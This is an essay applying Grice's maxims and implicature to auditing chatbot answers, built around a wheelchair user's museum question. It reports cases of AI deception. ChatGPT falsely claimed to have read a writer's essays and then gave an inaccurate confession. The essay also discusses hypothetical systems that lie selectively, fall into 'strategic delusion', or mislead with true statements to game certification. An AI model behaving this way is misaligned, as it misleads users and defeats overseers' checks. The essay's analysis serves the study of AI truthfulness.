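# Judging whether an AI answer is cooperative without knowing the system's intent

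## Grice's maxims and the place of intention in them

People in conversation generally assume that the other party is trying to help the talk along. The British philosopher Paul Grice built a theory on this observation in lectures at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) called the underlying rule the *cooperative principle*, which says that a contribution should be what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Under it he placed four groups of more specific rules, the *maxims*, which roughly require a speaker to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear.

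People now ask chatbots things they would once have asked a clerk, and they want much the same from the reply. But Grice wrote about speakers who have beliefs and purposes. Someone who receives a chatbot's answer can read the text and often look up the facts, but cannot tell what the system was trying to do, if it was trying to do anything. Grice's standard can still be applied to the extent that it doesn't depend on the speaker's mind, and the maxims themselves refer to the speaker's mind surprisingly little.

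### The four groups

The general rule of *Quality* is to try to make one's contribution true. Two maxims fall under it: do not say what you believe to be false, and do not say anything for which you lack adequate evidence. Grice gave each group of maxims a parallel from outside conversation. For Quality, it is that a cook who needs sugar does not expect her helper to hand her salt.

Under the maxim of *Quantity*, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Similarly, a man mending a car who needs four screws expects to be handed four, "rather than two or six".

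*Relation* has a single maxim, "Be relevant". Someone mixing a cake has no use for a good book, or even for an oven cloth, although the cloth would be useful half an hour later.

*Manner* concerns how a speaker says things. A speaker should avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly. The parallel is a helper who makes clear what he is contributing and does it promptly.

Grice did not think these maxims were equally important. He noted that people criticize a long-winded speaker less harshly than one who says what he believes to be false. He wondered whether the maxim against the latter belongs on the list, since the others seem to apply only once a speaker has satisfied it. He also had doubts about the maxim against saying too much, because the maxim of relevance might already cover it. He allowed that one might need more maxims, and researchers have since proposed some for AI.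 He admitted that he had written as if people talked only to exchange information as effectively as possible, which is too narrow for talk in general but about right for a factual question to a chatbot.

### One question, five answers

An invented case will serve throughout. A wheelchair user asks a chatbot whether a museum is open on Monday and whether it has a lift to the upper floor. According to the museum's record, it is open on Monday. The lift exists but is out of service until the 20th, and the Monday in question falls before that date. Here are five possible answers:

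- Answer A: the museum is open on Monday, and there is a lift to the upper floor.
- Answer B: the museum is open on Monday.
- Answer C: the museum is open on Monday, but the lift is out of service until the 20th.
- Answer D: the museum is open on Monday, and the lift is working.
- Answer E: a long history of the building, with the content of answer C at the very end.

Most people would want answer C. D is false, B leaves half of the question unanswered, and E makes the reader search for the one thing she needs. These judgments don't require a view about the chatbot's mind. Answer A is harder to judge because both of its statements are true.

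### What a checker has to know

Grice lists nine specific maxims, not counting the general rules that head Quality and Manner. They differ a good deal in what a person must find out before judging that one has been broken.

| Maxim | What a checker must know | In the museum case |
|---|---|---|
| Do not say what you believe to be false | The speaker's belief | Whether the system "believed" the lift was broken when it produced D |
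| Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence | The speaker's evidence | Whether anything available to the system supported "the lift is working" |
| Give as much information as the exchange requires | The purpose of the exchange, and the facts | That the asker needs a usable lift, and that B and A leave out its condition |
| Give no more than the exchange requires | The purpose of the exchange | That nobody asked for the building's history |
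| Be relevant | The purpose of the exchange | That the history has no bearing on a visit by wheelchair |
| Avoid obscurity; avoid ambiguity; be brief; be orderly | Mostly the text alone | How long E is, and where in it the notice about the lift stands |

Only one of the nine names belief outright. The sorting is not quite as clean as a table makes it look, though.

Under Grice's general rule for Quality, speakers should "try" to make their contribution true, and trying is surely something that happens in the speaker's mind. A checker cannot see that effort in a text, but she can check whether the contribution is true, which was the purpose of the effort. The rule is therefore still useful without its reference to the mind.

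The evidence a speaker has is also a fact about the speaker, but one that is easier to establish. It belongs to the system's *information state*, meaning the facts and evidence available to it when it answers, as distinct from its aims. If an auditor has a log of the documents that a chatbot retrieved, and the museum's current record is among them, she knows that D went against the available evidence, even if she doesn't know the chatbot's aims.

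Grice allowed that a question asked at the outset can fix the "accepted purpose" of an exchange. The wheelchair user's question does this, and anyone who reads it can tell what the answer is for. A checker can therefore identify the purpose without knowing the chatbot's intention, even though acceptance takes two parties and it is unclear what a chatbot's acceptance would amount to. The purpose of an idle chat is vaguer, as Grice also said, so a checker would have much less to go on there.

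The maxim of Manner can't be judged from the text alone. Brevity in Grice's sense means avoiding *unnecessary* length, and judging what is necessary requires some idea of the purpose. Obscurity depends on who is reading. Still, both judgments concern the text and its readers, not the author's state of mind.

### Who cannot see the belief

Nobody outside the system can directly check whether it follows the maxim that mentions belief. The wheelchair user sees only one answer. She couldn't read a human clerk's mind either, but she could hear him hesitate, and she has dealt with clerks all her life. An outside auditor may have thousands of answers and the record to compare them with, and she can ask again with one detail changed. This evidence shows what the system does across many cases, but not what it aims to do. It may have no aim at all, since philosophers dispute whether chatbots have communicative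 intentions. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, are among those who see strong reasons for doubt.

An AI system's beliefs are hardly easier to establish than its intentions. In *Truthful AI*, which proposes standards for what AI systems state, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) found it unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They expected such ascriptions to become useful as systems grew more sophisticated. They also pointed out that a rule penalising only statements that contradict a system's beliefs would give developers who wanted a system free to lie a reason to build one so hard to interpret that nobody could say what it believed.

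### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A system is *truthful* if everything it states is true, and *honest* if it believes everything it states. One can check truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, but to check honesty, one must first find out what the system believes and then compare the statement with that.

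Whether an answer is honest doesn't depend on whether it is true. Suppose a human clerk at a museum, relying on last month's notice, tells a caller that the lift is working when it is not. He is being honest, although his answer is false. Another clerk believes the museum is closed on Mondays but says it is open, just to get the caller off the line. He is being dishonest, even though the museum happens to be open on Mondays.

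Grice's maxim about belief concerns honesty, which is easily lost in paraphrase. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Implicature* gives the maxim as "Do not say false things", which drops the reference to belief. This change reverses the verdict on the clerk with the old notice, who kept the maxim as Grice wrote it but broke it as Edinburgh words it. (He may also have broken Grice's maxim about evidence, if a month-old notice is not adequate evidence.) For someone checking AI answers, the Edinburgh wording is the usable one because it can be applied without knowing what the system believes.

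Applying the belief maxim to a machine also has odd results. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it can never say what it believes to be false, so it can never break Grice's maxim, however many falsehoods it produces. Under the definition of honesty that Evans and colleagues use, the same chatbot would fail with every statement, since it would believe none of them. Neither result helps the person who wants to know about the lift.

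Another reason Evans and colleagues put truthfulness first is the risk of what they call "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system both for stating a certain falsehood and for being honest, the system can earn both rewards by believing the falsehood. It would then pass every test of honesty while misinforming everyone who asked. They also point out that it may be hard to decide whose beliefs to check, because future answers may come from networks of AI systems with no clear boundaries between them. They compare this to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false. One might well say that the company has lied, even though she has not.

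However, a system can meet a standard of truthfulness by keeping quiet. Evans and colleagues accept this. Their standard requires a system to avoid stating falsehoods, but almost never to reveal anything in particular. Answer B therefore passes, and so does answer A, because the museum does have a lift. They also describe a broader ideal, which includes not using true statements to mislead and being clear, informative and mostly cooperative in conversation, but they judge it too vague to serve as a precise standard. These further requirements roughly match Grice's other maxims. An audit of cooperation has to assess them despite their vagueness, because otherwise A and B will pass.

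### Where intention comes back in

We need Grice's notion of *implicature* to see what is wrong with answer A. An implicature is something that an utterance conveys without stating it, because the hearer may assume that the speaker is being cooperative. Grice's own example is very close to the museum case. A motorist tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but his remark would be irrelevant unless he thought that it was open, or at least might be, and had petrol to sell, so the motorist sets off for the garage.

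"There is a lift" works in the same way. The wheelchair user was plainly asking about getting upstairs, and a lift is no use to her unless she can ride in it, so she will understand that she can. Grice saw that a speaker can say something true and implicate something false, but can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. Answer C conveys that there is a lift but cancels the implicature that she can use it on Monday.

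Ordinary moral and legal language distinguishes A from D. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she replies that she has to work. If she does have to work but is going to the party anyway, she may be guilty of misleading Alan, though not of lying to him. In the entry's summary of the Quality maxim, speakers should not *convey* what they believe false or unjustified, where Grice wrote "say". Under the entry's wording, a clerk who knew about the broken lift and gave answer A would break the maxim. Under Grice's wording, he would have said nothing false, and the complaint would be that he told the caller too little.

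But Grice's theory of implicature refers to the speaker's mind far more than the maxims do. On his definition, a speaker who says one thing implicates another only if three conditions hold. The hearer must be entitled to presume that the speaker is observing the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle. Her remark must fit that presumption only if she *thinks* the further thing. And she must *think* that the hearer can work this out. This definition rests on Grice's general account of what it is for a speaker to mean something. The handbook chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* explains that the speaker has an intention directed at the hearer, and part of what she intends is that he recognise that very intention. If a chatbot has no thoughts or intentions of this kind, then answer A, strictly speaking, implicates nothing, although the wheelchair user will still set out for the museum.

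Grice's account of how people fail to meet a maxim also depends on the speaker's mind. They may violate it quietly, and so be liable to mislead. They may opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"). Two maxims may clash, as when a man who is asked where a friend lives replies "Somewhere in the South of France" because he lacks the evidence to be more exact. Or they may *flout* the maxim, breaking it so openly that the hearer is bound to notice and look for a further message. In Grice's example, a teacher's reference for a philosophy candidate praises only the man's English and his attendance at tutorials, and the reader gathers that he is no good at philosophy.

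The text of answer B does not show why it leaves out the lift. The omission might be a quiet violation. It might come from a clash, if the system had no information about the lift and did not guess. A determined reader could even take it as a hint that the lift is not worth mentioning. A checker can record that half of the question went unanswered without choosing among these readings. The word *breach* covers any failure of an answer to meet a maxim, whatever the cause. Flouting is a special case of breach, and identifying it requires knowing that the speaker expected the hearer to notice. The information state can sometimes rule out an explanation; for example, if the system had the museum's record, ignorance does not explain answer B.

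Grice's maxims presume a cooperative speaker, and a chatbot may not be one. Grice was unsure why people presume cooperation even of each other. He thought the dull but adequate explanation was that people do in fact behave this way, having learned the habit in childhood. He hoped to show that the habit is also reasonable for anyone who cares about giving and receiving information, but he was not certain that he could. A chatbot has no such childhood habit, but the reader does, and she applies it to the chatbot's answers. An answer can mislead her even if there is no real cooperation behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defendant who is asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery and answers that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He does not want to help the court find the truth, but the jury may still conclude that he was never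 in the bank.

Answer A can therefore come from very different sources. A clerk might give it to end the call, or because they have not read the notice on the lift door. A booking script that checks only whether a building has a lift would give it every time, and a language model might give it for reasons nobody can reconstruct. In each case the answer is literally true, but a woman in a wheelchair arrives on Monday and cannot get upstairs.

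## What an answer conveys when no speaker's intention can be consulted

Before an auditor can call answer A misleading, she must establish what it conveys. Grice's theory of meaning makes this difficult. If conveying something always requires an intention that the hearer is meant to recognise, a system without intentions conveys nothing, and the auditor has nothing to score. She couldn't even call answer D false for stating that the broken lift is working, because a meaningless string of letters cannot be false.

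### Whether the sentences mean anything

Stone and Stojnić present the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

- What chatbots output is meaningful.
- An utterance is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have the kind of intentions Grice described, because of how developers train them. Training steers a chatbot towards text that scores well on a *reward model*, a program that estimates which replies human raters would prefer. A reply may score well for reasons unrelated to what it conveys. Stone and Stojnić imagine a reward model that simply favours the word "Yes", so that a user who says she thinks the answer is P gets the reply "Yes, it's Q". The scores also reflect the pooled preferences of hired raters, whereas an intention of Grice's kind would have to be directed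 at the mind of the particular person reading the reply.

Someone has denied each of the three claims. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", deny that the output is meaningful. As Stone and Stojnić report the view, readers cannot help finding meaning in fluent text, but that meaning is an illusion when the text comes from a language model. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that chatbots lack intentions. On their "whole hog" view, ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent that knows things and wants things, and philosophers should rebuild their theories of mind and meaning so that they no longer treat human beings as the model for everything. Stone and Stojnić object that this leaves the main question open. We know a good deal about how ChatGPT works, but Cappelen and Dever don't explain what in those workings would be a communicative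 intention.

Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions, and they use examples from human speech to argue this. A doctor wants a nurse to give Mary her medicine at six. He glances at his watch, points at what he thinks is Mary's room and says "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch has stopped. The nurse gives the medicine to Jane at the wrong time, and can fairly claim to have followed the instruction. So the doctor's words meant something he didn't intend. Similarly, a quiz contestant who means to say "cats" but says "Rats belong to the family felidae" has said something false, and loses the point. If words had meaning only when the speaker intended that meaning, neither the doctor nor the contestant would have said anything.

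On this view, whether something is a word depends on the process that produced it. A speaker who uses the word "Spain" selects it from a vocabulary that she acquired from other speakers, who acquired it from others in turn. If a wave leaves the same shape on a beach, the shape is not a word, because no such process produced it. A language model also acquires its vocabulary from human text and selects from it, so Stone and Stojnić conclude that its words carry their ordinary meanings. The model need not follow the conventions of English on purpose, just as a chess program's output counts as moves even though the program doesn't intentionally follow the rules of chess.

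Stone and Stojnić extend the argument to words such as "it" and "her", whose reference changes with the context. Most philosophers think that the speaker's intention fixes the reference. Stone and Stojnić point to the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Readers find it faulty, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", although Thatcher is the only sensible candidate. Stone and Stojnić take this as evidence that a rule of English fixes the reference to the person in the matching position, here Reagan, whatever the speaker had in mind. This is probably the most contested part of their case, and they sketch it rather than defend it in full.

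An auditor can assess answer D without settling whether the system means anything by it. If Bender and colleagues are right, D means nothing, but the auditor can still record that English readers will take it as a report that the lift is working, and that the lift is not working. If Cappelen and Dever are right, D is a false assertion by an agent. The three positions describe the fault differently, but under each of them she has to check whether the lift is working. Stone and Stojnić make a related point with a thought experiment in which the same dialogue comes from hidden human workers, from a mindless program that stitches passages together, or from a present-day model. The user's experience is the same each time, and Stone and Stojnić think critics should judge the text by the same standard.

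This settles what an answer states. Stone and Stojnić's argument concerns the content of the chatbot's sentences, and they set aside whether the chatbot means anything by them. Answer A passes on content, since both of its statements are true.

### What an answer implies

The fault in answer A is what it implicates. In the table, the speaker says "there is a lift" and may implicate "you can use it on Monday". Grice's three conditions for conversational implicature differ in how much they refer to the speaker's mind.

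| Grice's condition | What text and context can settle | What depends on the speaker's thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is to be presumed to be observing the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle | Whether the setting entitles the hearer to presume this | Nothing |
| The hearer must suppose that the speaker thinks the further thing, or the remark will not fit that presumption | Whether the remark would serve its purpose if the further thing were false | Nothing directly: the hearer has to *suppose* a thought, whether or not it exists |
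| The speaker thinks, and would expect the hearer to think that he thinks, that the hearer can work this out | Whether an ordinary hearer could work it out | Whether the speaker actually thinks so |

Grice wrote that the speaker "is to be presumed" cooperative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature* credits the philosopher Mitchell Green with observing that this wording does not require any actual hearer to presume it. A company that offers a chatbot as an assistant gives its users grounds to presume that the chatbot is cooperative, whatever goes on inside the system.

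The philosopher Jennifer Saul put the most emphasis on this feature of Grice's theory. In *Speaker meaning, what is said and what is implicated* (2002), she argued that an implicature is not simply whatever the speaker hopes to convey or whatever the hearer understands. She called what the speaker believes he is implicating an *utterer-implicature*, and what the audience believes he is implicating an *audience-implicature*.

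She separated utterer-implicature from audience-implicature with two variations on Grice's reference letter. In the first, a professor thinks Fred is a poor philosopher and writes only that he is a good typist, expecting a philosophy department to infer the criticism. But Fred has applied for a job as a typist. His prospective employers find the letter helpful and have no reason to look for a further message, so the professor has produced only an utterer-implicature. In the second, Felix is an excellent philosopher, but his referee believes he wants a typing job and praises only his typing. The letter reaches a philosophy department, which concludes that Felix must be bad at philosophy. This is an audience-implicature that the referee never had in mind.

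What a speaker has "made available" to the audience lies between what the speaker intends and what the audience understands. Suppose a referee writes that Wesley's main virtues as a philosopher are punctuality, a good choice of fonts and an encyclopaedic knowledge of illegal drugs. The committee reads in a hurry, notices only "encyclopaedic knowledge", hires him and later complains. The referee can reply that the committee *should* have understood. On Saul's reading, implicature is normative because it concerns what hearers ought to work out rather than what they do work out.

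An auditor needs a notion of this kind because she cannot consult the chatbot's intentions and doesn't want to blame it for every odd conclusion a reader draws. However, Saul keeps Grice's requirement that the speaker think the hearer can work the message out. Under that requirement, Felix's referee has implicated nothing, and a chatbot without thoughts would implicate nothing either. To apply the notion to answer A, the auditor has to replace that requirement with a different one, that an ordinary reader could work the message out. Saul did not propose this change, and her critics would resist it.

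Wayne Davis, who wrote the Stanford encyclopedia's entry on implicature, thinks that what a speaker implicates does not depend on the audience. On his view, to imply something is to have certain intentions, and one person's intentions cannot depend on what another presumes. Saul reports that Davis accepts that when Carl says he feels sick and Diane replies "A flying saucer is nearby", she may well be implicating that the doctors on board could help him. Saul finds this hard to believe, since nothing in the conversation would let Carl work that out.

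On Davis's definition, a chatbot without intentions implicates nothing. But he also recognises implicatures that belong to sentences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, he explains that a sentence has an implicature if speakers conventionally use sentences of that form to imply something of that sort. "Some of the lifts are working" would normally convey that not all of them are, because people use "some" that way. A sentence on a screen can have this kind of implicature even if nobody meant anything by it. The idea helps less with answer A, where the inference depends on who is asking and why.

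In *Writing Letters in the Age of Grice*, Claudia Bianchi agrees with Saul that a speaker must make the message available, but insists that he must also mean it. She argues that Grice's three conditions only separate conversational implicatures from other kinds, and that all kinds are things a speaker means without saying. She also cites the reasoning Grice attributes to the hearer, which includes the step that the speaker "intends me to think, or is at least willing to allow me to think" what is implicated. And she asks why Saul, if norms determine what is implicated, doesn't treat Felix's letter as a real implicature, when the committee had every reason to read it as it did.

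Bianchi may well be right about Grice. If so, answer A has no implicature in Grice's sense, and the auditor should use a different word. That wouldn't mean the wheelchair user was wrong to conclude that she could get upstairs. Felix's committee read the letter sensibly, even though it was wrong about the referee's opinion. An auditor can judge whether a reading is sensible without deciding whether it counts as an implicature.

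In *Exhaustiveness, Normativity, and Communicative Responsibilities*, Miklós Márton and Tibor Bárány raise a different worry, that Saul doesn't explain where the hearer's obligations come from. They imagine a reader who tosses a coin to decide whether to presume that a letter is cooperative, and they cannot tell from Saul's account whether this reader is negligent or merely unlucky. They also describe a referee who thinks that Cecil wants a philosophy job, and who writes that he is punctual and never forgets the space after a comma. Cecil has applied to be a secretary, and the employers find the praise so thin that they conclude he is not a good professional. The referee wanted to convey this, but the employers reach it only by coincidence, because the two sides had different jobs in mind. Márton and Bárány conclude that the norms come from the *common ground*, the knowledge and purposes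 that both parties share. On their version, a speaker implicates what he can justifiably expect the hearer to work out from that common ground.

We can apply half of that formula to a machine. Nobody can establish whether a chatbot expects anything, but we can ask what anyone who gave the same answer to the same question would be *justified* in expecting. For example, someone who tells a wheelchair user that there is a lift should expect her to conclude that she can ride in it.

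Márton and Bárány also argue from cancellation. If implicature were only a matter of the hearer's obligations, they argue, it would be hard to explain how a speaker could remove those obligations by adding a few words. In a machine's case, this is easier to explain than they suggest, because the added words change what a sensible reader may conclude, regardless of who or what wrote them.

### Who is committed when a machine answers

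The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes an approach that starts from the social and normative side of language rather than from the speaker's mind. The linguist Bart Geurts has developed a view of this sort, on which to communicate is to share commitments. A clerk who tells a caller that the lift is working commits himself to her to act consistently with that. If the lift is not working, she has grounds for complaint against him, whatever he privately believed. He can also take on commitments through what he implies.

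Marina Sbisà's account of implicature is similar. As Bianchi summarises it, an implicature is something the speaker *should accept*, whether or not he believes it or meant to convey it. For the clerk who gives answer A, the test is whether he could reasonably respond to the caller's complaint with "I never told you that it was working," which most people would think a poor defence.

These views suit an auditor because they concern what follows from an utterance rather than the intention behind it. But someone has to hold a commitment, and with a chatbot it isn't obvious who does. The system can produce the words of someone who takes responsibility. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. It praised the essays, and when she grew suspicious it replied, "I am actually reading them—every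 word." It had not retrieved them, and the lines it quoted were not hers. When she pressed further, it produced a confession that was also inaccurate, because it still implied that it had read some of the essays. A person who behaved like this would lose her trust and perhaps her business, but it is unclear what the chatbot could lose.

The commitment might instead belong to the people who built or deployed the system. This is plausible for older programs, such as a railway's departure board or a bank's form letters, because their designers decided what each line would express and when. Stone and Stojnić think that this reasoning fails for chatbots, whose designers do not choose the form or content of particular answers. That seems right about meaning, but responsibility may work differently. A museum that puts a chatbot on its website in place of a clerk invites visitors to rely on its answers,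 and could hardly disown answer A just because nobody at the museum wrote it. A developer who built a general-purpose chatbot and knows nothing about this lift is further removed from the answer.

The auditor can work out what an answer conveys without deciding who would have to honour the commitments that come with it. She needs to know what anyone who gave that answer would be committed to.

### Reading answer A step by step

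These arguments suggest a procedure with four steps:

1. Fix the question and its purpose, using only what the conversation and its setting show.
2. List what the answer states, including what words such as "it" and "there" refer to.
3. Add what a reasonable recipient may infer.
4. Check whether the text cancels any of those inferences.

The *reasonable recipient* is a hypothetical reader with ordinary knowledge and care, similar to the reasonable consumer in advertising law. She can use roughly the same information that Grice allowed a hearer, which Márton and Bárány quote in full: the conventional meaning of the words, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that all this is available to both parties. A chatbot may not "have" information in the sense this last condition requires. The auditor can instead consider what was in the conversation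 when the system answered, so that the system isn't blamed for failing to address a need nobody had mentioned.

The first two steps are quick for answer A. The purpose of the wheelchair user's question is clear, and the answer states only that the museum is open on Monday and has a lift to the upper floor.

The third step takes the most judgment. Grice requires that the hearer *must* suppose the further thing, and auditors can test this by imagining that the inference is false and asking whether the answer would still serve its purpose. "There is a lift" is useless to her if the lift doesn't run on Monday or is too narrow for a wheelchair, so she may infer that it runs and that she will fit. She can't infer that there is a café upstairs, because the answer is just as useful without one. Whether she may infer a step-free entrance is harder to judge. She can't reach the lift if there are steps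 at the front door, but she asked only about the upper floor, so two careful auditors might disagree. They should record the disagreement rather than hide it in a score.

It also helps to write the inferences down before looking up the facts. An auditor who already knows about the broken lift will find the inference about Monday obvious, and may never think of the one about the narrow door.

Nothing in answer A cancels the inference that the lift runs on Monday, but a single clause in answer C does. A standing notice on the chatbot's page that answers may contain errors is a less clear case. The notice gives the reader a reason to double-check, but it appears under good and bad answers alike and doesn't indicate what to doubt, so it doesn't cancel the inference about the lift. The sentence "I could not find out whether the lift is in service" would cancel it, even if the system had no information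 about the lift except that it exists.

Answer A therefore states two truths but conveys a falsehood, and it does so only as a reply to this question. If a student of architecture asks which museums in the city were built with lifts, the same words convey nothing about next Monday, just as praise of Fred's typing conveyed different things to a philosophy department and an employer of typists. An auditor cannot carry out the procedure without seeing the questions as well as the answers.

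The procedure identifies what readers are *entitled* to conclude. A woman who has often found lifts broken may not believe answer A at all and may telephone the museum, but the answer conveys the same thing to her as to any other reader. Measuring what readers actually believe requires experiments.

### Hints and plain failures

So far the reader has assumed that the answer is meant to help and has used that assumption to fill in what it leaves unsaid. In flouting, the answer openly breaks a conversational maxim, and she has to keep assuming that the speaker is cooperative at a deeper level, despite evidence that he is not.

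Suppose a man gives an experienced editor a short story and asks whether it is any good. She replies that the spelling is excellent and the margins are even. He will understand that she doesn't think much of it. Now suppose that he pastes the story into a chatbot and gets the same reply.

Grice's reasoning about the reference letter, part of which Bianchi quotes, shows why the two cases differ. If the referee wanted to be uncooperative, he need not have written at all. The candidate is his pupil, so he cannot lack information, and he knows the reader wants more than this. So he must be trying to convey something he is reluctant to write down. The same reasoning works for the editor.

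A chatbot's goodwill, knowledge and reluctance are hard to infer from its reply. It replies to almost anything, so a reply doesn't show goodwill. It may well lack information because a file failed to load, as when Guinzburg's essays were never retrieved. Reluctance is the hardest to judge. A company can instruct its chatbot to avoid harsh verdicts, and the text might look very much like tact. But a writer asking for feedback cannot see that instruction, and a system that has lost the file could produce the same sentence.

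A person reading a chatbot's answer can miss a hint or find one that isn't there. In another of Saul's cases, a referee praises Cedric's typing to suggest that he is a weak candidate, but someone has falsely told the committee that this referee always writes irrelevant letters. The committee misses the hint, and on Saul's account nothing has been implicated, because the committee doesn't presume that the referee is being cooperative. People who know that chatbots sometimes give irrelevant answers are in a similar position, except that what they have heard is true. They would have good reason to miss a hint if a chatbot ever gave one. Felix's committee made the opposite mistake when it read an innocent letter as damning. A writer makes the same mistake if he gives up on a decent story because a chatbot mentioned only its margins.

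Márton and Bárány reach the opposite conclusion about a case almost identical to Cedric's. They hold that the implicature exists because the referee was justified in expecting his readers to understand, and a rumour he had never heard doesn't change that. Their argument doesn't extend to the chatbot's hint, because the rumour about the referee was false and unknown to him, while the unreliability of chatbots is common knowledge. Anyone who used a chatbot's hint to pass on a verdict would therefore not be justified in expecting readers to understand it.

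An auditor should therefore treat an apparent hint from a chatbot as a plain breach. The reply about spelling and margins doesn't answer the question, and she should not give it credit for what a subtle reader might infer. If readers are likely to infer something false from it, she can note that as a further risk.

This rule allows indirect language. Familiar irony and stock phrases have conventional meanings, so a reader can understand them without a theory of the speaker. A user can also ask for indirectness. If the man had asked for a review that condemned the story politely, the remark about the margins would be what he asked for, and he would know from his own request how to read it.

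## Standards of fault that do not require intent

After working out what an answer conveys, an auditor still has to decide whether it is at fault. People usually blame a clerk who lies more than one who misreads a notice, but the auditor can't tell whether a chatbot's false answer is a lie or a mistake. She needs a rule that doesn't depend on the system's intent.

A standard of fault that does not require intent could take four main forms. It could prohibit all false statements, only negligent false statements, anything likely to mislead a reasonable recipient, or functional deception, which roughly means misleading people systematically and to the system's own advantage. The first two cover only what an answer states, while the third also covers what it implies or leaves out. Functional deception is a pattern of behavior, so a single answer is rarely enough to establish it.

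### False statements

The simplest rule forbids a system from stating anything false. To apply it, an assessor only has to compare what an answer states with the facts. Answer D fails this test, while A, B and silence pass.

Evans and colleagues prefer such a rule to one about honesty because a system's beliefs are hard to check, and because the harm a falsehood does doesn't depend on whether the system believed it. They expect future systems to choose, from the many coherent things they could say, whatever best serves some purpose, such as making a sale. If nothing in that choice favours the truth, the result can do as much damage as a lie. They therefore redefine a lie, for AI, as a false statement that some process has selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth.

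Such lies could be hard to catch. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that adapts to each user could tell falsehoods to the people who know least about a topic and the truth to the experts who could expose them. They also think society can hold AI systems to a higher standard than people, since monitoring a machine is cheaper and its freedom to lie matters less.

Evans and colleagues judge the statement rather than its effects, because a rule against *harmful* falsehoods would require an assessor to trace what happened long after the conversation, and the assessor would miss everyone who never found out that they had been deceived.

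A flat ban on falsehood is too strict because it covers unavoidable errors. Suppose the museum's record lists the lift as working, but the lift breaks down five minutes before the chatbot answers. If the chatbot says the lift is working, its answer is false, but no system could have done better with the same information.

### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues define a *negligent falsehood* as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Unlike a flat ban on falsehood, this definition takes into account how likely the statement was to be false and whether a system could have recognised the risk.

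The negligence standard is based on likelihood because assessors don't always know what is true either. How much risk is acceptable depends on the context and on how confident the statement sounds. A statement that is more likely true than not can still fail if it claims far more certainty than it deserves. If there is a 60% chance that the lift is working, "The lift is working" would probably fail, while "The lift may be working, but I can't confirm it" would probably pass. Because the standard depends on likelihood, answer D can be negligent even if the engineers finish early and the lift runs on Monday. The full term in *Truthful AI*, "negligent suspected-falsehood", makes this slightly clearer than the shorter name does.

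Under the definition, an assessor must also consider what was feasible, given the information the system had, how well contemporary AI can understand the subject, and the field's standards of evidence. The system's reason for making the statement doesn't count. The assessor might give the museum's record to several other current chatbots. If nearly all of them notice that the lift is out of service, the one that gave answer D should have noticed too. The test will become harder to pass as AI improves, which Evans and colleagues intend.

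Someone must then be held responsible for the falsehood. This may be the developer, if it built a system that doesn't reliably aim at the truth, or the *principal*, meaning whoever gives the system its instructions. If the system relied on a reputable outside source that was wrong, the statement probably wasn't negligent and nobody deserves a penalty. But a developer or principal that supplied the bad information itself is still responsible. For example, a museum that runs its own chatbot and gives it last year's lift notice would be responsible for answer D.

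Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of institution to apply the standard. *Certification* bodies would test a system before deployment. *Adjudication* bodies would examine statements that people report afterwards and decide whether a statement, or the system as a whole, fell short. The assessors could be a small group of experts, a dispersed group like the editors of Wikipedia, or people working with AI. Developers should be able to present evidence in a statement's favour, and many rulings should stay provisional, so that one mistaken ruling doesn't permanently stop AI systems from repeating a true statement.

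Economists disagree about how minimum wages affect employment, and an assessor should not choose a side on unsettled questions like this. The proposal would penalise overconfidence on such questions and allow almost any view stated with suitable doubt. A system could even say that the earth is flat if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. This lowers the stakes of a wrong ruling, but Evans and colleagues still worry that political interests could capture the assessors and use them for censorship or propaganda.

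### Whether certified answers would earn too much trust

A standard against negligent falsehoods could lead people to trust AI answers more than they should. Suppose a museum's chatbot earns more reward in training when people decide to visit, and must pass certification. It can no longer give answer D, but it can still mislead the wheelchair user with answer A, which brings her to the museum just as effectively and so earns the same reward. Because she has heard that the chatbot is certified, she doesn't telephone to check.

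Certification that removed plain falsehoods but left misleading truths could even be worse than having no standard. Plain falsehoods are often easy to catch, and people who catch a few learn to be wary. Without them, people might trust the chatbot for much longer. Developers would also train their systems to satisfy the assessors, and wherever the assessors make mistakes, that differs from training for truthfulness.

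Expressions of doubt can mislead too. If a chatbot that has the museum's record says "I have no idea whether the lift is working", the reader will gather that the museum has published nothing about it. Yet Evans and colleagues hold that a less confident statement is always less likely to count as a negligent falsehood. An auditor with a log could call the chatbot's answer a false statement about its own information. Without a log she would have little to go on, and *Truthful AI* accepts that indirect evidence often can't settle whether a system's statements about itself are true.

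The best reply in *Truthful AI* is what Evans and colleagues call *truthfulness amplification*, in which a user who suspects that she is being misled asks the system further questions. She could ask whether a day of her own research would change her mind, or whether an independent auditing firm with a public record of past judgments would call the last three minutes of the conversation misleading. If the system had been misleading her, it would have to admit this to be truthful, and refusing to answer would look suspicious.

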